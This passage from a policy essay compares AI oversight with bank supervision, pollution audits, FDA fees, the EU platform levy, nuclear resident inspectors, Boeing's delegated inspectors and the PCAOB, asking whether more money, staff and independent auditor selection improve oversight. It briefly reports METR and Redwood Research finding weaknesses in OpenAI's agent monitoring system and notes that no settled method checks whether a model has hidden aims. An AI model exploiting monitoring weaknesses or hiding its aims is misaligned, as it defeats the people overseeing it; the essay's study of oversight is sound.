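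This work also informs lawmakers. On 30 September, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face incident and similar problems across the industry (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Without METR's investigation, the senators would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own account.

METR cannot make a company act on its findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the company's evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This would make a sudden withdrawal embarrassing, but it does not oblige a company to keep a particular auditor.

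In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found weaknesses in the version they examined, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI told METR it had fixed the ones that affected the system in use. METR had not checked that claim and would need OpenAI's permission to do so.

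## Do more money and more inspectors change what companies do?

METR can inspect only what developers agree to show it, so it is hard to tell how much a bigger staff would help. Banks and factories cannot refuse inspection, and researchers have studied what happened when the amount of inspection changed but the law did not.

### A region that lost its bank supervisors

The most dramatic case comes from American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, a few months after getting approval, the regional bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. It offered employees little money to relocate, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Most of the 11 who stayed were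 clerks or junior assistants, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts, as Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) describe in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. Later in the decade, a supervisor was normally responsible for no more than three thrifts.

Texas had wanted the headquarters since the 1950s and got it once Arkansas's members of Congress had lost some influence, so the move was not a response to the thrifts' condition. Federally chartered thrifts also followed nearly identical rules everywhere, which let Kandrac and Schlusche compare how lending changed inside and outside the district. For example, if risky lending had risen by five percentage points in the district and by one elsewhere, they would have attributed four points to the loss of supervision.

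They found that risky property investments, such as loans for construction and commercial buildings, rose about 3.5 percentage points more as a share of assets at thrifts in the district than at thrifts elsewhere, after adjusting for local conditions. By the end of 1985 the difference was more than seven points. The district's thrifts also grew 15–21% faster.

Without accounting devices such as deferred losses, these thrifts' capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, fell by about 1% of assets. But they were using such devices more, so their reported capital rose slightly compared with thrifts elsewhere and they seemed to be getting safer. An overseer that relied on the thrifts' own reports would have missed the problem.

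The falling price of oil is the obvious alternative explanation, since Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. But risky lending also rose faster in Arkansas than in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state produced much oil. Leaving out Texas made almost no difference to the result. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the lending results, because they calculated it from how often risky thrifts failed in other districts. Failures in the district were also unusually expensive, which the final version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), attributes to slower closures and a larger share of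 bad assets.

The headcount understates how much expertise the district lost. The people who left were supervisors, who could judge whether a loan was sound and press a thrift's directors to change course. The district kept more of its examiners, who worked for a federal board in Washington and mostly checked the thrifts' books against the rules. In early 1986 other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The gap in risky lending stopped growing when they arrived, although they had never dealt with these thrifts.

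This is strong evidence that an industry takes more risks when supervision almost disappears, but it is a poor guide for a regulator that has 100 supervisors and is deciding whether to hire 20 more.

### Banks that get extra attention

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied smaller differences in supervision in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks through twelve districts whose boundaries date from 1913. Each district gives extra attention to its own largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in New York had $2.6 trillion. A bank with $20 billion would therefore rank near the top in St Louis and far lower in New York.

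Confidential records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. The top banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and risk rating would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then matched these banks with lower-ranked but otherwise similar banks in other districts.

The top-ranked banks had 15–25% lower ratios of bad loans, and their earnings varied less, especially in downturns. On average, 20% more supervision was associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings. The extra supervision did not measurably reduce profits or significantly slow the growth of lending, which matters because companies often argue that closer supervision will hold back their growth.

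But the extra attention was not assigned at random. The biggest bank in a region may have loyal customers or weak competitors, which could also make it safer, and Hirtle and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this out. They also cannot tell which of the supervisors' activities made the difference. The comparison excludes the very largest banks, which most resemble the leading AI developers, because they had no equivalent in another district. The study is therefore weakest as a guide to overseeing those developers, which is where an AI overseer would most want to use it.

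### Extra visits to factories

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. It covered about 960 plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of them, and the timing of the extra visits was also random. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

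The likely reason is that the regulator already concentrated on the worst polluters. Half of the plants got less than one ordinary inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer of the extreme violations that the regulator was most likely to punish. In Becker's terms, the extra visits barely raised a typical plant's chance of paying a penalty.

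Duflo and colleagues used the results to model the regulator's choices. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. If 100 targeted inspections cut pollution by 30 tonnes, adding 100 random ones would double the number of inspections but cut only about 10 tonnes more.

Even so, the regulator had poor information on its plants' pollution, and the model's results suggested that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A separate experiment in Gujarat addressed one source of the poor information, the way plants' outside auditors were chosen and paid.

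| Study | Change in oversight | Who decided where the effort went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Nearly all field supervisors left, for about two years | Two remaining supervisors | Risky lending rose by 3.5 points of assets, and by over 7 at its peak |
| Hirtle and colleagues | More than twice the expected hours | Supervisors | Bad-loan ratios 15–25% lower |
| Duflo and colleagues | Twice as many inspections | Random assignment | Slightly better compliance |

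The three results are consistent if the first few inspectors do the most good and later ones help mainly when they can choose what to examine. The supervisors in the second study could spend their extra hours on whatever worried them, but the Gujarat inspectors had to visit plants that they would often have skipped for good reason.

An AI overseer hardly needs help choosing which developers to watch, because there are only a few leading ones, but it does have to choose which of their models, safeguards and internal records to examine. If CAISI doubled its staff but the companies still decided which models it tested and when, it would be in a similar position to the Gujarat inspectors.

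### Fees on drug companies

An overseer can pay for more staff with an industry levy, a compulsory fee on the companies it regulates. The best-known example is the fee that drug companies pay the FDA. In the late 1980s, companies often waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug, and AIDS patients and their supporters protested against the delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge for applications and spend the money on reviewers. The fee was $100,000 at first and is now above $4 million for an application with clinical data.

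Congress attached two conditions to the fees. The FDA may collect them only if its ordinary public funding stays above a minimum, which stops Congress from replacing tax funding with fees. The agency also had to accept deadlines. By 1997 it had to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. It later shortened the standard target to ten months.

The number of staff working on drug reviews roughly doubled between 1992 and 2004, from under 1,300 to about 2,500. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

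*Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that reviews became faster as the FDA's staff grew, whether fees or taxes paid the salaries. The main advantage of the fees was therefore that they raised money Congress had not been willing to provide.

Carpenter was more worried about the FDA's review deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. A reviewer who is short of time might approve a drug with unanswered questions rather than miss the deadline.

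Very few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise. The true figure for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that they could not reproduce the results with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some of their data but said the link remained. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern.

The GAO's simpler comparison showed little change. Companies withdrew 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, although the increase looked larger over shorter periods. Faster approval also helps patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that it had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs could have taken at most about 56,000 years.

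The fees that drug companies pay the FDA probably did more good than harm, but the deadlines that came with them may have made some decisions worse. An AI overseer could adopt the fees without the deadlines, but it would have more trouble keeping companies from influencing how it spends their money. The FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, and for the first decade it could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The companies were paying for faster reviews, and the FDA put its staff on that work.

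### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU charges the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, for supervising them under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online content. The European Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them by the number of services to get a basic amount. It then adjusts this amount for each service's number of users and for how much of the year it was on the list of supervised services.

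Suppose the Commission expects to spend €50 million on 25 services. The basic amount per service is €2 million, so a service with twice the average number of users would owe about €4 million. But a company's total fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year, according to Euronews (2025). If the company made a profit of €2 billion, it would pay €1 million.

A company that made a loss pays no fee, however many users it has. Meta objected to this when it first sued over the fee, because the rule leaves profitable companies with more of the bill. The rule could soon matter for AI too. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI will owe no fee for any year that follows a loss, though ChatGPT will add to the Commission's work.

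The Commission charged €58.2 million in fees in 2024 and €54.8 million in 2025, about six times what the US government allocates to CAISSI. Every company paid the 2025 fee on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

The Commission has had more trouble spending the fee. In 2025 it used only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had collected for that year, leaving more than a quarter unspent. Staff costs accounted for half of the difference. The Commission recruited 80 people, but later than planned, so the fee paid for the equivalent of only 138 full-time staff over the year. The surplus will reduce what it needs to charge for 2027. The AI Office, which belongs to the same department, might hire just as slowly if it had its own levy.

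The Commission increased its enforcement in 2025. It sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal cases and issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The fee's contribution to this increase is unclear, since a new law would have produced more cases each year anyway.

Companies have challenged the fee from the beginning. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on what Meta and TikTok owed for 2023. The Commission had estimated user numbers from the figures of two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). The court objected that the Commission had set out its method in an annex to each company's bill. It held that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, a type of general regulation that Parliament and the member states can veto.

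The companies won but did not get their money back. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay, so they kept the annulled decisions in force while the Commission corrected the method. They gave it up to 12 months from the date the judgments become final (Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), *Digital Services Act*). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could correct the method by amending a regulation it already had. The court did not decide whether the outside firms' figures were a fair way to count users, which was one of the platforms' main complaints (Tar and Newman (2025), *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees*).

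The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, and TikTok's case is also under appeal. The 12 months cannot start until the appeals end. Meanwhile, companies have sued over later fees. By March 2026 there were eleven cases, six of them about the 2025 fee. The companies object to the user figures and to basing the cap on a whole corporate group's profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

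Meta's first fee was about €11 million, which is tiny for a company its size. But the method for calculating the fee will determine what Meta pays every year, so it has the same reason to fight it in court as Galanter's car manufacturers. Anyone designing a levy for AI developers should expect similar lawsuits and put as much of the formula as possible in the law.

### Higher pay for specialists

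Congress has also tried paying regulators more. In 1989, after the thrift crisis, it exempted the main bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not get similar freedom until 2002.

The GAO reported in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Lawyers, accountants and examiners were leaving at more than twice the rate of people in similar government jobs. Departures fell after the SEC raised its pay, but by then the stock market had also crashed, so private firms were hiring fewer securities lawyers. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop came from higher pay.

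Higher salaries did not solve the SEC's recruitment problems. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress gave the agency a much larger budget, but civil-service procedures slowed its hiring of accountants and examiners. A 2003 law let it bypass those procedures. The AI Office faces the same obstacles, and CAISI's parent agency can already pay some specialists more. Simpler hiring could help both sooner than a new pay scale would.

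Well-paid staff can still lack the right expertise. The SEC received several detailed complaints about the investor Bernard Madoff before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Its inspector general later found that the agency had assigned inexperienced people to the case and had not verified Madoff's trades with outside parties. An agency that pays more can hire people who know how to do this, but its managers still have to assign them to the right cases.

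### Inspectors who stay on site

Being close to a company helps an inspector notice things that don't appear in its reports. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) found that banks relied more on borrowed money after their regulator closed a nearby field office. The effect was stronger where the closure left supervisors with a longer drive.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. It began the programme in the late 1970s and extended it to every site after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each plant normally has at least two resident inspectors. They walk around the site, watch tests, read maintenance records and attend meetings, while specialists visit for more technical inspections.

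Federal rules require the plant's operator to give these inspectors a free office and let them go anywhere its own employees may go. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. METR's team at Anthropic has offices and similar access, but a nuclear operator cannot withdraw the inspector's access or decide which inspector it gets. Nuclear operators also pay fees that cover nearly all of the NRC's budget, but they have no say in which inspectors the money pays for, so the NRC can combine a levy with daily access.

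Inspectors can become too friendly with people they see every day. The NRC limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant, and inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate. But rotation means that each new inspector needs time to learn how a plant works. For AI, a seven-year term would be far too long, since a developer may replace its models several times in one year. But an inspector who moved every six months would hardly have time to learn how the company trains and monitors its models.

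Large banks have on-site examiners too, and their regulators also rotate them, usually every few years, which may be too slow. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision before the financial crisis. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. In 2014 another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, decided to move some of its examiners from the banks' buildings to its own offices. This gives examiners more contact with colleagues who don't spend their days with bankers, but they overhear less at the banks.

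Resident inspectors also cannot force their superiors to act. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. NRC staff had suspected that the plant had cracks that could cause such leaks and had drafted an order to shut it down for inspection, but the agency let it run for several more weeks. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC had staff on site, legal power and good reason for concern, so a capacity gap does not explain the delay.

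### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, instead authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. The company still pays them, and a small team of FAA staff oversees them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office responsible for them had about 45 people.

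Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know about the aircraft were unaware of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

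With more engineers, the FAA might have reviewed MCAS itself and caught the problem. It had the legal power to do so, and the House transportation committee's investigation (2020) found that it had delegated too much. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. A larger technical staff would not have prevented that or stopped Boeing's pilots from lying, though engineers who tested the software themselves would have had less need to trust the pilots.

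In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. The NRC's inspectors don't have this problem because the company running the plant does not decide their pay or promotion.

The FAA's acting head defended delegation to senators in 2019 by saying that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve individual company representatives, made it illegal for managers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. AI overseers will probably have to delegate as well, since developers run far more tests than any public body could repeat. The FAA's experience suggests that an overseer should at least have its own experts handle questions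 about the most serious dangers, and should be told about any change in the product that could affect an earlier answer.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after supervisors had spent years finding problems there. The bank had grown very quickly by taking deposits from technology companies, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning.

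The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 supervisors issued six warnings about how it managed its cash but still rated its cash position satisfactory. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

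Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal tools they could use. Hirtle and colleagues explain that supervisors can start with a private warning and, if a bank does not respond, move on to public orders, fines and limits on its growth. Silicon Valley Bank was also one of the largest in the San Francisco district, so by Hirtle and colleagues' reasoning it should have received more attention than a similar bank in New York.

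The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, and then the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly. Staff said a policy change after 2018 had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size. A staff of the same size under the same instructions would probably have written the same warnings and hesitated as long.

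Capacity still played some part. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, but a team meant for smaller banks supervised it until 2021. The specialists for larger banks then had to begin a new round of reviews, which delayed a judgement on the bank's existing problems. More experts could have shortened that delay, but someone would still have had to decide that six warnings were enough to justify action.

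## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the auditee-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Becker's condition for deterrence applies to the auditor too. Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to lose the next five years of work if it writes an honest but damaging report. Keeping quiet then gains it $1 million. To deter it, the penalty must exceed $50 million if the chance of getting caught is 2%, or $5 million if the chance is 20%. An overseer can also remove most of the gain by choosing the auditor itself, because the company then can't drop the auditor over a damaging report.

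### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The state's pollution regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could not measure them all itself. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking pollution readings. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but auditors and people at the plants both said that a report could cost as little as $200–300.

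*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid it a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

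Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. Repeat measurements showed that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, the share of false readings fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it had been assigned than at those that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

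Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The effect size depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction was about half as large, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

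Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its utilities, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The regulator had also been under pressure to use the audits. Pande (2016), in a teaching case about the experiment, describes how manufacturers asked the Gujarat High Court to scrap the audits because nobody acted on the results. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives".

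The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

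The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no repeat checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. An auditor who faces repeat checks but still needs to please the plant has a reason to report accurately and a reason not to. An auditor assigned at random but paid only $200 cannot afford to take the readings. The experiment therefore gives little guidance to an overseer that can pay for only one of the changes.

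### Did the reform last?

Gujarat kept only part of the new system. The regulator's leaders approved it in 2012 but needed the court's permission, and began assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee in January 2015. 3ie, which supported the study, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that repeat on-site checks had still not begun. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggested that the regulator might lack money or staff, or that existing auditors might have resisted.

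India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the pollution reports, covering 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, the CAG found that the readings in these reports did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from automatic monitors. It also found that the regulator had not asked the auditors about missing data. The CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", mainly because the reports left out plants' total emissions and were not available to the public.

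This does not prove that auditors had gone back to lying, because twenty-six reports are a small sample and a plant's emissions can change between visits. But one would expect mismatched readings if nobody repeats the measurements, and the regulator was poorly placed to start repeating them. The state government abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, leaving 505, although the number of permits the regulator had granted had more than tripled in about a decade.

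Other Indian states studied Gujarat's system without adopting it. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require "a random assignment method" for matching environmental auditors with projects. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a company assigns, so it is unclear how completely the rules will end the auditee-pays model.

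### Inspecting financial auditors

American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) now inspects the auditors' work. Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Three former heads of the SEC had argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Congress instead gave the choice of auditor to a committee of each company's independent directors and relied on inspections to keep auditors honest.

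The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and penalises those that break the rules. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and read the working papers to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. About 1,500 firms are open to inspection, more than half of them outside the United States, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC staff gears up to absorb PCAOB duties* (2025).

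An industry levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of this. The companies have no say in choosing the inspectors, but the SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its budget. Inspections are expensive. The PCAOB expected to inspect 930 audits in 2024, according to its *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. Its budget that year was nearly $400 million, or about $400,000 per inspected audit, although the budget also pays for setting standards and enforcement.

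Research on the inspections is mostly favourable. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the fact that the new system reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. It found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the system applied to it, which suggests that they trusted the figures more, but doesn't show that the figures were more accurate. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 law, and that they tended to be worse auditors than the firms that stayed.

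Evidence from abroad helps separate the effect of inspections from the law's other effects. Foreign companies listed in the United States had to follow the same law, but some governments refused to let American inspectors examine their local auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. Countries that admit inspectors may still differ in other ways from those that don't. Auditors might also issue more warnings out of caution, but caution doesn't explain the fewer signs of manipulated profits as easily.

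China kept PCAOB inspectors out until 2022. It let them in after Congress passed a law that would have banned trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. In the first inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of the four it examined at PwC in Hong Kong. These eight audits are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general, because the inspectors chose which ones to examine. But for years before 2022, the PCAOB had enough staff to inspect these firms and lacked only access.

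### Weaknesses of the PCAOB

Even a regulator with a large inspection budget deters bad work only if auditors cannot tell which audits it will inspect. The PCAOB had such a budget, but in 2015 KPMG hired one of its employees, who brought along a confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection. KPMG staff later obtained more of this information and used it to revise their working papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

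Investors also see only part of what inspectors find. If the PCAOB criticises an audit firm's system of quality control, the law keeps the criticism secret as long as the firm fixes the problem within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but a company choosing an auditor may not learn about those problems.

The PCAOB is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish it and transfer its work to the SEC, which asked for an extra $100 million to do that work, about a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending. The plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. The SEC then replaced most of the board and appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair. It cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay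 by 52%, CFO Dive reported.

The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its new plan concentrates enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. The board also wants inspectors to pay more attention to firms' quality-control systems. But in June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

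One board member defended a smaller budget by noting that inspectors had found fewer deficient audits in both 2024 and 2025. Results for the six largest firms improved again in the reports published in August 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Better audits could need less checking, but if auditors improved because they expected inspections, cutting them could undo the improvement. Inspectors also choose which audits to examine, so a lower rate of deficiencies might reflect different choices or gentler judgements. The PCAOB could resolve much of this uncertainty by examining a random sample of audits every year to the same standard.

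### Breast implants and their certifiers

Europe had a similar problem with medical devices. Before a manufacturer can sell most higher-risk devices in the EU, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products or factories. The manufacturer pays for the certificate and can choose among notified bodies in different countries, so a strict body may lose business to a lenient one.

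The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women received its implants before the French authorities stopped sales in 2010. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it always gave advance notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before each visit. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which would have shown what PIP was buying.

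TÜV Rheinland was many times larger than PIP, so a capacity gap does not explain the failure. The law also did not clearly require TÜV Rheinland to do more. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though it had to act if it saw signs of a problem. A French appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland of negligence in 2015 (Team-NB, *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out*, 2015), but France's highest court overturned that ruling, and a Paris court found the company negligent in 2021.

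The EU responded by having joint teams of officials from several countries and the European Commission assess notified bodies, at first by agreement. A national authority might hesitate to close a notified body that employs local people, but foreign officials have less reason to protect it. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, counted twelve notified bodies assessed by October 2013, at least five of which had been sanctioned. Three of them lost their designation under the main law on medical devices. In September 2013 the Commission made joint assessments compulsory and recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years.

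Five out of twelve is a high proportion, though the officials may have started with the notified bodies that worried them most. Other bodies left without being sanctioned. Citeline's *Can A Device Remain On EU Market When Its Notified Body Ceases* reported that some lacked the resources to meet the stricter requirements. About 80 notified bodies had certified medical devices in 2012, but only 20 had qualified under a tougher EU regulation when it took effect in May 2021. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines, partly because the remaining bodies could not handle all the applications.

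The departures suggest that the joint assessments removed weak certifiers, but they do not show that the remaining ones catch dangerous devices more often. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, so the EU, like the PCAOB, only increased an auditor's chance of getting caught. Gujarat did that and also reduced what an auditor could gain by lying. The AI Act relies on notified bodies for some high-risk systems, and manufacturers will choose and pay them in the same way.

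### Could AI audits work like this?

These reforms depended on having something definite to check. Two competent people who measure the same chimney in the same week should get similar results. Financial accounts involve more judgement, but an inspector can at least see whether the auditor confirmed a company's bank balance. Claims about AI vary much more:

| Claim | Can an auditor measure it? | Is a repeat check cheap? |
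|---|---|---|
| A released model refuses to help make nerve agents | Yes, as a share of requests | Yes, with new requests that the developer has not seen |
| The developer has reported every serious incident | Yes, if its records are complete | No, because someone has to establish which records exist |
| A model cannot carry out a major cyberattack | Partly, since it may fail only because the test was poor | No, because experts may need weeks |
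| A model has no hidden aims | There is no settled method | No |

The claim about nerve agents would suit Gujarat's system well. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refuses 99% of such requests, and an overseer sends the model 1,000 new ones. The model should answer about ten. If it answers 40, chance is extremely unlikely to be the reason, and either the auditor's figure is wrong or the auditor used much easier requests. A specialist has to write the new requests, but the overseer can then use them on many models until developers learn what they are.

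A repeat check is much less useful for a claim that the overall risk of catastrophe is low. When METR and Anthropic disagreed over the company's warning threshold, a third expert would only have added another opinion. Paying auditors for accuracy would not work here, because nobody would know which of them was right.

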